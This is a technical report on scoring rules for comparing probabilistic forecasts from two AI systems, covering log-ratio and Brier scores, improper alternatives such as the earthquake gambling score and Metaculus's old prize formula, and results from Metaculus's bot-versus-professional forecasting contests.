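Oddly, with these numbers, B's expected score is better under A's forecast than under B's own. Lad and Sanfilippo found this in about 10 to 15 percent of randomly chosen pairs of forecasts over three outcomes.

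They justify the swap by arguing that both forecasters prefer it and that the ordinary plus sign is arbitrary, since a forecaster who values its net gain at zero would be equally willing to receive that gain or its negative. They also reject the idea of a true probability q behind the events, so the identity above would not persuade them that the ordinary sign is right.

For someone choosing between two AI systems, the swap is hard to recommend. On a yes/no question, with y equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no and a above b, their formula works out to an award of k(y − b) for A and k(a − y) for B, where

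k = 1/√(a(1 − a)) + 1/√(b(1 − b)).

A's expected lead is then k(2q − a − b). This is zero when q is halfway between the forecasts, just as under the Brier score, so on a single question the swap leads to the same verdict as an ordinary proper score. But k depends on what the systems report. If A believes 80%, it expects an award of 0.91 by reporting 80% and 2.42 by reporting 99%. If A cares about its lead over B instead, it should shade towards B: reporting 61% raises its expected lead from 0.91 to 1.60. Either way the swap gives up the incentive to be honest, which was the main attraction of a proper score. (It also breaks down if B reports exactly 50%, since B's net gain is then zero whatever happens and the formula divides zero by zero.)

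Lad and Sanfilippo report a preliminary trial on daily stock returns. Under ordinary log scores, one forecasting method improved steadily on the other. Under the swap, the lead switched several times, and the method that had lost under log scores finished ahead. The choice of comparison therefore matters in practice, but we can't tell from this trial which comparison was right, because nobody knows the true distribution of stock returns.

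### When one system knows more

Both systems can still expect to score better than the other only if each keeps its own probability after learning the other's. Pennock and colleagues noted about betting that keeping one's own probability in this way ignores what the rival may know.

Suppose an event happens half the time. B sees a signal that is right 80% of the time, and reports 80% or 20% accordingly. A sees no signal and reports 50%. Both are honest and calibrated. Events that B calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and events that A calls 50% likely happen half the time. A's log-ratio score is −47.0 when the signal is right and +91.6 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−47.0) + 0.2 × 91.6, or −19.3 points per question.

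If A learned that B had said 80% but stuck to 50%, it would expect to win 22.3 points, which is more than 40 points too high. If A knows how good B's signal is, then before hearing B's forecast it should expect to lose 19.3 points, and it should switch to 80% if it is allowed to hear the forecast.

A still does best by reporting honestly when it can't see B's forecast. A negative expected lead is therefore not evidence of dishonesty, and an honest but uninformed system will lose money on average under a scheme that pays according to the lead.

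A's expected lead over B is nonnegative if A reports the correct probability given everything it knows, and what it knows is enough to work out B's forecast. B's forecasts don't have to be calibrated or even reasonable. Given A's information, B's forecast is a fixed number b and the correct probability q is A's own report a, so A's expected lead is D(a, b), which is never negative. The average over everything A might know is therefore also nonnegative. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove the general result for every strictly proper score. Equality holds only if the two forecasts always coincide.

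Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that a scoring rule is proper if and only if the correct conditional forecast gets the best expected score in every such setting, so no improper score can give the same guarantee.

A doesn't need to know B's forecast, as long as that forecast would add nothing to A's information about the event. For example, if B starts from the same information as A and then adds random noise, A can't predict B's forecast but loses nothing by ignoring it.

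Holzmann and Eulert also show that if two systems both report correctly and one has all of the other's information and more, the better-informed system has at least as high an expected score, and a strictly higher one unless the extra information never changes its forecast. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of three forecasters who make ideal use of low, moderate and high amounts of information, along with a pessimist and an optimist. The log score and the continuous ranked probability score both ranked the forecasters as the theory requires. An improper score ranked the pessimist first, and a significance test would have supported that ranking.

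The conditions for these guarantees are hard for an AI system to meet. It is easy to give A access to B's forecasts, or to every article B reads, but hard to make A's report the correct probability given all that material. A system that sees B's forecast but gives it too little weight can still have a worse expected score than B.

A system with extra knowledge can also score worse if it is overconfident. Suppose B has its 80% signal but reports 99% or 1%, and A still reports 50%. Under the log score, A now leads by 23.6 points per question, because B is penalized heavily on the 20% of questions where it is confidently wrong. Under the Brier score, B still leads, by 0.054, so the two rules disagree about which system is better.

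### When the log and Brier scores disagree

Which system's forecasts are better depends on what the forecasts are for. Suppose a user acts when the forecast is above some threshold c, and that acting costs c and saves 1 if the event happens. If the true probability of the event is q, acting is worth q − c on average, so it is the right choice when q is above c.

If A's forecast is higher than B's, they give different advice only for thresholds between b and a. There, a user who follows A acts and one who follows B doesn't. A proper score adds up these differences over all thresholds, with some weight w(c) on each:

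A's expected lead = integral from b to a of w(c)(q − c) dc.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights. The Brier score has w(c) = 2 at every threshold c. The log score has w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 51 at 2% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and A forecasts 0.01% while B forecasts 3%. The squared errors from the true chance are about 0.0001 for A and 0.0004 for B, so A has the better expected Brier score. But A's KL divergence is 3.6 points and B's is 0.9, so B has the better expected log score, by 2.7 points per question.

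Suppose the event would cause a loss of $1,000, so the expected loss is $10. A precaution that costs $1 is worth buying, but someone who trusts A's 0.01% won't buy it and will be $9 worse off on average. A precaution that costs $20 isn't worth buying, but someone who trusts B's 3% will buy it and be $10 worse off on average. A's forecast leads to bad decisions at thresholds from 0.01% to 1%, and B's does at thresholds from 1% to 3%. B's range is about twice as wide, so B has the worse expected Brier score. The log score puts so much weight on the lowest thresholds that A has the worse expected log score.

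Proper scores can disagree in expectation about which of two forecasts of a yes/no event is better only if one forecast is too high and the other too low. If both are on the same side of the true probability q, then q − c in the formula has the same sign for every threshold c between them, so the nearer forecast has the better expected score whatever the weights.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares two forecasts that differ from the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. Their expected Brier scores are equal, but the forecast nearer to 50% has the better expected log score, unless the true probability is 50%, in which case the log scores also tie. So whenever the true probability is not 50%, a forecast with a slightly smaller error can have a better expected Brier score but a worse expected log score.

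The band of forecasts on which the two scores disagree is narrow in the middle of the scale and wide near the ends. If the true chance is 70% and B forecasts 60%, a forecast from A above 70% beats B on both scores up to about 78.9% and loses on both above 80%. If the true chance is 1% and B forecasts 3%, every forecast below 3% beats B on the Brier score, even 0%, but a forecast below 1% has to be at least 0.175% to beat B on the log score.

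These examples have at least one system reporting a wrong probability. Honest, calibrated systems can produce the same disagreement if each knows something the other doesn't. Let A have a signal that is right 80% of the time on every question. B knows the answer for certain on 30% of the questions, and says 50% on the rest. The expected scores are:

| | A: a fairly good signal every time | B: certain on 30%, clueless on 70% |
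|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.160 | −0.175 |
| Log score × 100 | −50.0 | −48.5 |

A wins on Brier and B wins on log, though neither has made a mistake. Foster and Hart (2026) construct a similar case in *Proper Calibeating* with two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts. Switching from the Brier score to the spherical score, which is also bounded and proper, reverses the comparison. Checking that both systems are calibrated therefore doesn't guarantee that different proper scores will rank them the same way.

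Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all proper scoring rules rank two forecasters the same way if both use correct models with no estimation error and one's information includes the other's. Few pairs of AI systems will meet these conditions, since two models trained on different data, with different search tools, will each have information the other lacks.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) shows that one forecast can beat another under every suitable score even when both are highly imperfect. The same-side rule above is a simple case. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 40% beats one of 70% under any strictly proper score, even though 40% is far too high.

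### How often the choice changes a ranking

Theory shows that rankings can flip, but how often they do is an empirical question, and the evidence points both ways.

On a single yes/no question, the two scores always rank the systems the same way, because the system that gave the actual outcome more probability does better on both. The rankings can differ only when scores are averaged over several questions or when a question has more than two options.

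Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, used five years of results from a Stanford midterm exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. He ranked the students by total log score and by total quadratic score, which is the Brier score on a different scale, and found a rank correlation of 0.991. The two rankings agreed less on single questions. On one question, switching from the log score to the quadratic score would have lowered a tenth of the students by at least 21% of the class ranking.

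Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found far less agreement. Among ten volunteers who had all forecast the same 21 yes/no world events, the rank correlation between the Brier and log scores was only 0.15. One volunteer came third on the Brier score but last on the log score because of extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The winner on the log score came fourth on the Brier score. By a count from their table, the two scores put 21 of the 45 pairs of forecasters in opposite orders, close to the half expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

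The two scores probably agreed more in the Stanford study because the students knew that the log score would determine their marks. That gave them a strong reason to avoid confident mistakes, and the two scores tend to agree when there are few of those. Merkle and Steyvers also had only 21 questions, and in a sample that small, one or two bad misses can determine someone's place on the log score. I would treat 0.15 as a sign that the scores can disagree in short contests with overconfident entrants, rather than as an estimate of how they usually relate.

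A larger comparison in the same paper was steadier. Merkle and Steyvers took 624 people who had each forecast at least eight events and compared each of them with the average forecast of the whole crowd. The average beat 519 of the 624 on the Brier score, and a similar share on the log score. They then tried other proper scores, using weights of the form

w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting both α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. Unequal values shift the weight towards low or high thresholds. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which puts most of the weight on low thresholds, the crowd's average forecast beat only 333 people, barely more than half. In these data a "yes" meant that something had changed, such as a leader losing office. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but this score penalized it heavily when something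 did.

Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing the ratio α/(α + β) first, to reflect how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed event. In their data, once that ratio was fixed between 0.2 and 0.8, the sizes of α and β made little difference.

### The case for each score

Bickel argues for the log score. On a question with several options, it always gives the higher score to whoever gave the right answer more probability. The quadratic score can give that person the lower score, and students who lose marks this way will reasonably complain. The log score is also the one that fits with Bayes factors for updating the weight given to each forecaster.

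Bickel's other argument concerns forecasters who hedge their reports because they dislike risk. Assuming a standard (exponential) form of risk aversion, he calculated that hedging usually distorts reports least under the log score. But the distortion was small. Reports moved by less than four percentage points when the difference between a perfect score and a know-nothing score was a tenth of the forecaster's risk tolerance. Machete replies that a forecaster's preferences need not take that form, or depend on the score at all.

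The main argument for the Brier score is that one disastrous forecast can't outweigh all the others. The score is also symmetric. Reporting 60% when the true probability is 80% worsens the expected score by 0.04, and so does reporting 80% when the true probability is 60%. Bickel credits Savage with proving that no other proper score has this symmetry for yes/no events, and Reinhard Selten with extending the result to events with more outcomes.

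Symmetry is not always desirable, though. Under the log score, a forecast of 0.01% when the true risk is 3% loses 14.2 points in expectation, while a forecast of 3% when the true risk is 0.01% loses only 3.0. This asymmetry may well suit people who use forecasts to guard against rare disasters. Someone who mostly makes decisions near even odds gains little from it and still has to accept the log score's sensitivity to wrongly recorded outcomes.

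Metaculus uses the log score, while *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with a measure of calibration, all of which can be computed from the same forecasts and outcomes. The operator should still announce beforehand which score decides the contest, because an operator who chooses afterward can determine the winner whenever the two scores disagree.

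## Why other functions of the likelihood ratio fail

The log-ratio score has no lower limit, and a score of 28.8 points is hard for most people to interpret. An operator might prefer to use the ratio itself as A's score, map it to a range from −1 to 1, or count how often A gave the actual outcome a higher probability than B did. Each of these gives A a score h(r), where r is the likelihood ratio at the outcome that happened and h is a function other than the logarithm.

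Many functions of the likelihood ratio guarantee that a truthful A has a nonnegative expected score against any B, but only the logarithm also makes the truth A's best report against any B. A proof of the first guarantee can easily be mistaken for a proof of the second, and this mistake has caused much confusion in published work on earthquake forecasts.

If equal forecasts score zero, so that h(1) = 0, the stronger guarantee implies the weaker one. A can always score zero by copying B, so if truthful reporting maximizes A's expected score, that score must be at least zero. The weaker guarantee doesn't imply the stronger one, because a truthful A can be ahead on average and still get further ahead by misreporting.

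### When a truthful forecaster is never behind on average

Suppose A reports the true probabilities. Its expected score is the sum of a(x)h(r(x)) over all outcomes. Since a(x) equals b(x) times r(x), this is the same as

sum over x of b(x) × r(x)h(r(x)).

So A's expected score is the average of r h(r), weighted by B's probabilities. If the function f(r) = r h(r) is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, and h(1) = 0, this average is an f-divergence.

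An f-divergence can't be negative because of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. For example, 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but their squares average 1.25, more than the square of 1. Under B's probabilities, r averages 1, because multiplying b(x) by a(x)/b(x) gives a(x), and A's probabilities add up to 1. The average of f(r) is therefore at least f(1), which is zero. *Information Measures* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives this argument in one line.

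When h(r) = ln r, the convex function is r ln r and the f-divergence is the KL divergence. Other choices of h give other well-known measures. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (Bec, Le Corre and Garivier, 2026) lists several, including two chi-squared divergences, the total variation distance and the reverse KL divergence, which is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped.

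The reverse KL divergence, which comes from h(r) = −(ln r)/r, shows how little incentive this guarantee gives A to report truthfully. In the interest rate example, with A at 80% and B at 60%, A scores −0.22 if the bank cuts and +1.39 if it doesn't. A's score is negative when it gave the outcome a higher probability than B did, and positive when it gave a lower one. If 80% is the true probability, A still averages +0.10, and a truthful A never averages less than zero, whatever B reports. But A could do far better by reporting a tiny probability for a cut, because its score if the bank cuts grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

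### Why honesty requires the logarithm

Now suppose A is free to report anything, and ask when the truth is its best choice. If A raises its probability for outcome x by a small amount, r(x) rises by that amount divided by b(x), and the score for x rises by h′(r(x)) times as much. The outcome happens with probability q(x), so A's expected score rises at the rate

q(x)h′(r(x)) / b(x).

At an honest report, q(x) = a(x) and the rate becomes r(x)h′(r(x)). But A has to take the added probability from some other outcome y, which lowers its expected score at the rate r(y)h′(r(y)). If the two rates differ, A can do better than the honest report by moving a little probability between x and y. So an honest report can be best only if r h′(r) is the same for every outcome.

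On a yes/no question this links just two ratios, one for yes and one for no. Unless the forecasts are equal, one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1. The two can be any such pair, depending on the forecasts. If A says 2/3 and B says 1/3, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. If A says 60% and B says 20%, they are 3 and 0.5. So r h′(r) has the same value at 2 as at 0.5, and the same value at 3 as at 0.5. In general, for any ratio u above 1 and any ratio v below 1, the forecasts

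b = (1 − v)/(u − v) and a = ub

produce exactly those two ratios. Every ratio above 1 is therefore linked to every ratio below 1, and r h′(r) must equal a single constant c throughout. That means h′(r) = c/r, so

h(r) = c ln r + d.

The constant c has to be positive, since otherwise the truth would be the worst report or no better than any other. If equal forecasts earn zero, d is zero, and only the log-ratio score and its multiples remain. (The argument assumes that h has a slope everywhere. Counting wins has a jump at r = 1 and needs a separate check.)

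Other proper scores for yes/no events, such as the Brier score, are consistent with this because they score a single forecaster without a rival. Turtel and colleagues trained models on five such scores. Suppose a forecaster gets s(p) when the outcome that happened had probability p in its report. The same argument then requires p s′(p) to be equal at p and at 1 − p, because those are the only two probabilities that appear together in a yes/no forecast. Its values at 70% and 60% can differ. For the Brier score, p s′(p) is 2p(1 − p), which changes with p but is the same at 70% and 30%. Jiao and colleagues credit this result to a 1972 paper by Fischer.

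A third outcome removes that freedom because a forecast can then contain 70% and 10% together, or 60% and 10%, so the scores for all probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012) state in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* that, with more than two outcomes, a proper score that uses only the probability given to the actual outcome must be logarithmic, apart from a positive multiplier and an added amount that depends only on the outcome. On yes/no questions, a rival whose forecast can vary has the same effect as a third outcome.

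A scoring rule for yes/no events can treat the two outcomes differently and still be proper. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) suggests such a rule for earthquakes and other rare events. A forecaster who reports probability a receives 1 − a, plus ln a if the event happens. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score is p ln a + 1 − a. This is highest at a = p, because its slope, p/a − 1, is positive when a is below p and negative when a is above it.

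It is possible to write the Brier score as a function of the likelihood ratio, but only for one particular rival. Take

h(r) = 1/4 − (1 − r/2)².

If B always says 50%, then r/2 is A's probability for what happened and h is A's Brier score plus a quarter, so A should report honestly. But suppose B says 20% and the true chance is 70%. If the outcome is yes, h is highest at r = 2, which A reaches by reporting only 40%. Over both outcomes, A's expected score is highest when it reports about 37%. Many formulas therefore work for scoring a system against a fixed 50% baseline, but there is no such choice when the baseline is another system and the score uses only the ratio.

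### Three tempting alternatives

In the table, B's forecast is 20%. The second column gives the average score of a truthful A when the true chance is 30%, and the last two columns give the reports that maximise A's average score. The scores are not multiplied by 100.

| Score | Truthful A's average at 30% | Best report if the truth is 30% | Best report if the truth is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln r | +0.028 | 30% | 70% |
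| r − 1 | +0.063 | 100% | 100% |
| (r − 1)/(r + 1) | +0.013 | 29.3% | 66.6% |
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | −0.4 | anything below 20% | anything above 20% |

The score r − 1 has a natural meaning. It is the profit in dollars from the one-dollar bet at B's odds described earlier. A truthful A's average profit is

sum over x of [a(x) − b(x)]² / b(x),

which is a chi-squared divergence and can't be negative. In the interest rate example it is about 17 cents if A's 80% is correct.

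But A's expected profit is a linear function of its report, as it was under the "obvious" rule in the die example. If the true chance of a cut is 80% and B says 60%, A would average 33 cents by claiming to be certain of a cut, twice as much as by telling the truth. When there are more than two outcomes, A does best by putting 100% on the outcome that B underrates by the largest factor, even if that outcome is unlikely. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are 60%, 20% and 20%, and B gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. A would average a dollar by putting 100% on the third outcome, compared with 11 cents by reporting the true probabilities.

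The score (r − 1)/(r + 1), which equals (a − b)/(a + b) if the event happens, looks much more reasonable. It lies between −1 and 1, so a forecast of 0% can't produce an infinite loss. It is zero-sum, because swapping A and B only reverses the sign. The function r h(r) is convex, so a truthful A never has a negative expected score.

Even so, the truth is not A's best report. If the true chance is 70% and B says 20%, A averages 0.2525 by reporting 70% and 0.2534 by reporting 66.6%. In general, A's best report is the one for which the average of the two forecasts has odds equal to

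√(true odds × B's odds),

where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. If no report achieves this, the best one is 0% or 100%. In the example, the odds are 7/3 and 1/4, which gives an average forecast of 43.3%, and 66.6% is the report that produces it.

The gain here is tiny, but the distortion can be much greater for rare events. When both q and b are small, the best report is approximately

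q − (√q − √b)²,

or zero if this is negative. A should therefore understate every rare risk unless B's forecast happens to be exactly right. If B's forecast is at least four times the true chance, A should report practically zero.

If we only count wins, a truthful A can lose to B on average. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%, A forecasts 30% and B forecasts 20%. A gave the event the higher probability, so it wins only when the event happens and loses 70% of the time. A could reverse the result by reporting 19%. The log-ratio score favours the truthful A on average, because A gains 40.5 points when the event happens and loses only 13.4 when it doesn't.

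All three alternatives are nonlinear functions of the log-ratio score. Raising e to the power of that score gives r, the bounded score flattens it at both ends, and counting wins keeps only its sign. *Who has the best probabilities?* warns that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper. Its example is a weather forecaster's bonus, which should be proportional to the Brier score instead of depending on whether the score passes a threshold.

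A ratio of scores can cause the same trouble as a ratio of probabilities. Forecasters often report a "skill score", which is 1 minus the forecaster's squared error divided by a comparator's. *Who has the best probabilities?* points out that this score is improper when the comparator is also scored on the actual events, unless the comparator is uniform. Suppose the comparator, B, forecasts 20%. Its squared error is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by it gives A's squared error sixteen times as much weight when the event doesn't happen. On a single question, if A believes the probability is 70%, it maximizes its expected skill score by reporting about 13%.

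### The gambling score in earthquake forecasting

Seismologists have used the bounded score under another name. They often divide a region into thousands of cells and give each one a probability of at least one earthquake above a certain size within a set period. Different models may cover different cells, and some only issue alarms instead of probabilities. Zhuang (2010) and Zechar and Zhuang (2014) proposed the parimutuel gambling score to handle such cases. In each cell, every forecaster stakes one unit, divided between yes and no according to its probabilities. Those who bet on the actual outcome then share the whole pot in proportion to their bets on it. A forecaster's net gain is

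its probability for what happened / the forecasters' average probability for it − 1.

With only A and B, the average is (a + b)/2, and the gain is (a − b)/(a + b), which equals (r − 1)/(r + 1).

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove that this score is improper in general. They describe the two-forecaster case as strictly proper, but their proof establishes only that the forecaster closer to the truth is ahead on average. If m is the average of the two forecasts, then

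4m(1 − m) × A's expected score = (b − q)² − (a − q)².

The right-hand side is A's expected lead on the Brier score. So a truthful A is never expected to be behind, and on any single yes/no question the same system is expected to lead on both the gambling score and the Brier score.

The two-forecaster score is not proper in the sense used elsewhere in this report, because reporting the true probability doesn't maximise A's expected score. A's gambling score is its Brier lead divided by 4m(1 − m), so the question's weight depends on what A reports. When A expects to lead, it can increase the weight by moving the average forecast, m, towards 0% or 100%. The varying weight also means that the gambling and Brier scores can rank a pair of imperfect systems differently when the operator adds up scores over many questions.

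Serafini and colleagues show the failure, though they call it an improper use of a proper score. It arises when seismologists score each model separately against a common reference model and rank the models by the results. In their example, the true probability is 0.1%, comparable to estimates made for the area around L'Aquila in the days before its 2009 earthquake. If the reference model gives 0.4%, a model that gives 0% scores about 1.00 per thousand cells on average and ranks above a model that gives the correct 0.1%, which scores only 0.90.

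In another calculation, Serafini and colleagues compared a model that gave each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake with one that gave a third of that. They preferred a model only if a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. In a direct comparison, the Brier, log and gambling scores all favoured the 0.1% model if more than 12 cells had an earthquake, and the lower one if fewer than two did. When they scored each model against a reference of 0.5%, the gambling score favoured the 0.1% model only if more than 24 cells had an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than nine did. They calculate that if the 0.1% model is exactly right, scoring against this reference picks the wrong model a third of the time and the right one less than once in 10,000 trials.

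With three or more forecasters, even the direct comparison fails. Suppose the true probability of a rate cut is 60%, and A says 80%, B says 60%, and C says 30%. The average forecast is 56.7%. A's expected gambling score is +0.032 and B's is +0.005, although B's forecast is perfect. With C at 30%, A would beat B on average with any forecast between 60% and 90%. The score rewards a system for being on the opposite side of the truth from the group's average. Serafini and colleagues find that the range of wrong forecasts that can beat a perfect one widens as more forecasters join. Metaculus's peer score doesn't have this flaw, because the gap between A's and B's peer scores doesn't depend on C's forecast.

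Serafini and colleagues note that researchers used the gambling score to evaluate global and Italian earthquake forecasts in situations where it is improper. They add that the developers of Italy's new seismic hazard model used it, with two other scores, to decide how much weight to give different models. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), a later study of Italian forecasts, treats propriety as essential and discusses the log score among its main examples. *Earthquake magnitude dependence* (2026) compares models of earthquake size by summing the gain in score, in natural-log units, over successive earthquakes.

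### The only divergence of both kinds

If a score is the difference between two proper scores, a truthful A's expected lead is a Bregman divergence. If a score is a function of the likelihood ratio that meets the convexity condition above, the expected lead is an f-divergence. Jiao and colleagues prove that only the KL divergence and its multiples are both. Previous proofs required at least three outcomes, and the earliest required five. Their proof also covers two outcomes, which matters here because many forecasting questions are yes/no.

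It follows that no proper score has a chi-squared divergence as its expected lead, and that no function of the ratio can reproduce the Brier score's squared distance. This result is different from the derivation of the logarithm above, which started from A's incentives. Jiao and colleagues start from the divergence and don't ask how anyone might have obtained it.

The theorem depends on probabilities adding up to 1. Bec and colleagues note that for positive quantities without that restriction, the whole family of alpha-divergences belongs to both classes.

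Jiao and colleagues also prove a result about merging outcomes. Suppose A correctly gives three options 30%, 20% and 50%, and B gives them 15%, 10% and 75%. The ratio of A's probability to B's is 2 for each of the first two options, so learning which of those two happened doesn't help show whether A or B is the better forecaster. If the operator merges them, A gives the merged option 50% and B gives it 25%, so the ratio is still 2. A's expected lead on the log score is 14.4 points both before and after the merger. Its expected lead on the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all the options, rises from 0.095 to 0.125, even though the merger neither removed nor added relevant information.

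Every score based on the ratio passes this test, since the ratio doesn't change. But among proper scores for three or more outcomes, only the log score always passes. Jiao and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is the only Bregman divergence that never changes under such a merger, again apart from a multiplier. Yes/no questions have no outcomes to merge, and many other scores pass.

### Prizes paid in raw ratios

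Metaculus once used a formula that paid prizes according to raw likelihood ratios. It compared each forecast with the median forecast of the community. For a yes/no question that resolved yes, a forecaster's relative score was the logarithm of its probability divided by the median. Metaculus averaged this over the life of the question, added up the results for the tournament, and calculated

take = coverage × e^(sum of relative scores).

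Coverage measured how much of the time the forecaster had taken part. Each forecaster received a share of the prize fund equal to their take divided by the sum of all forecasters' takes.

An exponential undoes a natural logarithm, so the second factor is the product of the forecaster's ratios on all the questions, if its forecasts and the median stay fixed while each question is open. One version of Metaculus's FAQ defines the relative score with base 2 but still raises e to the power of the total, which would raise every ratio to the power 1.44. However, the explanation that Metaculus (2022) published when it changed its leaderboards from base 2 to natural logarithms shows that the second factor uses natural logarithms. Its worked example uses them throughout, and the change did not affect the prizes.

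In that example, four contestants compete for $1,000 over three questions. The best contestant has a total score of 1.85 and coverage of 75%, which gives a take of 4.78 and a prize of $779. A contestant with a score of −0.23 and coverage of 83% gets $108.

A contestant who wants the largest expected prize has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 99 other contestants each report 60% on a single question, and A believes 80%. With equal coverage and a fund of $1,000, A expects $11.64 if it reports honestly and $13.25 if it claims to be certain. In such a large field, A's own ratio hardly affects the total, so its prize is almost proportional to its ratio, and the best report is the same as for r − 1. With only two contestants, the median cancels and A's share of the fund on one question is a/(a + b). This share is half the gambling score plus one half, so if A believes 70% and its rival reports 20%,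 A should report 66.6%.

Metaculus described the original system as "built on the incentive-compatible Kelly betting rule". That is right for a contestant who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its take, since the logarithm turns the product of ratios back into a sum of log scores. But the formula doesn't make honesty the best policy for a contestant who wants as much money as possible on average.

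Using the exponential also rewarded copying the median. A forecaster who matches the median has a ratio of 1 on every question, so their relative score is zero but their take equals their coverage. Metaculus calculated that a simple bot copying the median would have finished first in one tournament and won about 15% of the prize fund. Metaculus responded by hiding the median for part of each question's lifetime.

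Longer tournaments made the payments more unequal. If one forecaster's relative score averages 0.05 per question higher than another's, the first forecaster's prize is 2.7 times as large after 20 questions and about 148 times as large after 100, assuming equal coverage. In *New Tournament Scoring*, a post on Metaculus's site, Sylvain notes that with enough questions a single person would win everything. Across the past tournaments analyzed in the post, the top forecaster received an average of 41% of the fund. In March 2024, Metaculus replaced the exponential with the square of each forecaster's total peer score.

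## Collecting the scores and testing the difference

A's expected lead over B is an average over an endless supply of questions. An operator has a few hundred answered ones at best, and has to judge from those whether A forecasts better or was lucky. Getting from single scores to a verdict takes five steps:

1. Put the same questions to both systems, and use the forecasts that stand at the same moment.
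2. Before the first outcome, fix each question's weight, the rule for missing forecasts and the grounds for cancelling a question.
3. Score every question that those rules let in, whatever happened.
4. Average the log-ratio scores.
5. Estimate how far luck could have moved that average.

### Which questions count

Operators can select questions by outcome without meaning to. Suppose a tournament asks many questions of the form "Will this happen by 31 December?", each with a true chance of 20%. A forecasts 20% and B forecasts 40%. Over the full year, A leads B by an average of 9.2 points per question. But in June, only the questions whose event has already happened have answers, and A trails B by 69.3 points on each. Operators can avoid this bias by counting each question only after its deadline, even if the answer came early.

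Cancelled questions carry a similar risk. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for bots. Cancellations harm the comparison if the operator knows which system would gain, but not if the operator decides from the question's wording alone.

Bots also miss questions, because a provider goes down or a reply comes back in the wrong format. The operator can drop such a question for both systems, which is fair if the gaps are random, but often they aren't. For example, Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so a bot's worst numeric forecasts are left out instead of lowering its score.

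Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, so a missed question counts as zero and good bots have an incentive to answer everything. In spring 2026, a bot that had answered only 51 questions came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. In a contest between two systems, ranking by total score discourages the weaker one from answering, because it could do best by answering nothing.

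ForecastBench, a benchmark discussed below, replaces each missing forecast with 50%. If B correctly says 90% on a question that A misses, the 50% lowers A's score by an average of 36.8 points. Four such misses would lower it by more than 124 points, the margin by which professional forecasters beat a team of bots over 99 questions in the spring tournament. Whatever rule is used for missing forecasts, the operator should report how many there were.

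Rankings are especially sensitive to this. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

Weights matter less, at least in the one case where Metaculus published a check. It gave less weight to some overlapping questions in the spring tournament, then recalculated the ranking with equal weights. The top ten bots were the same, and only the eighth and tenth swapped places.

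### Bots against professional forecasters

The best documented use of the log-ratio score is Metaculus's comparison of a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and the average of their probability curves on numeric ones.

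The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus also chose the bot team by its results on other questions, because choosing the ten best bots on the same 99 questions would have rewarded luck. The intervals Metaculus gives for the leading bots imply that luck typically moves a bot's average by about 3.7 points over 99 questions. If all 173 bots had been equally good and their luck independent, the ten highest averages would still have been about 7 points too high.

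The professional team had three days per question and could discuss it, while the bot team had the last hour and a half. The score therefore compares two ways of producing a forecast, including the time and teamwork involved.

The table shows the bot team's average log-ratio score against the professionals. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the expected lead in 95% of such samples.

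| Season | Bot team's average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The professionals were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons. The bots' scores seem to get worse over that year, but the intervals are wide. As Metaculus noted at the time, the bots' expected score could have been about −15 throughout. The questions had also changed. The 2024 seasons had only yes/no questions, and in Q2 2025 the bots averaged −14.8 on yes/no questions but −32.9 on multiple-choice ones.

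Metaculus had one rough yardstick, a bot that used GPT-4o throughout with only small changes to its prompt and news source. It fell from 4th of 55 in Q3 2024 to 82nd of 96 in Q2 2025. This suggests that the other bots were improving, and perhaps the professionals were too. (Ranks are a crude measure, since they also depend on how many new bots join.)

The 18.8-point improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. It is about four times its standard error, the typical size of the error that luck produces.

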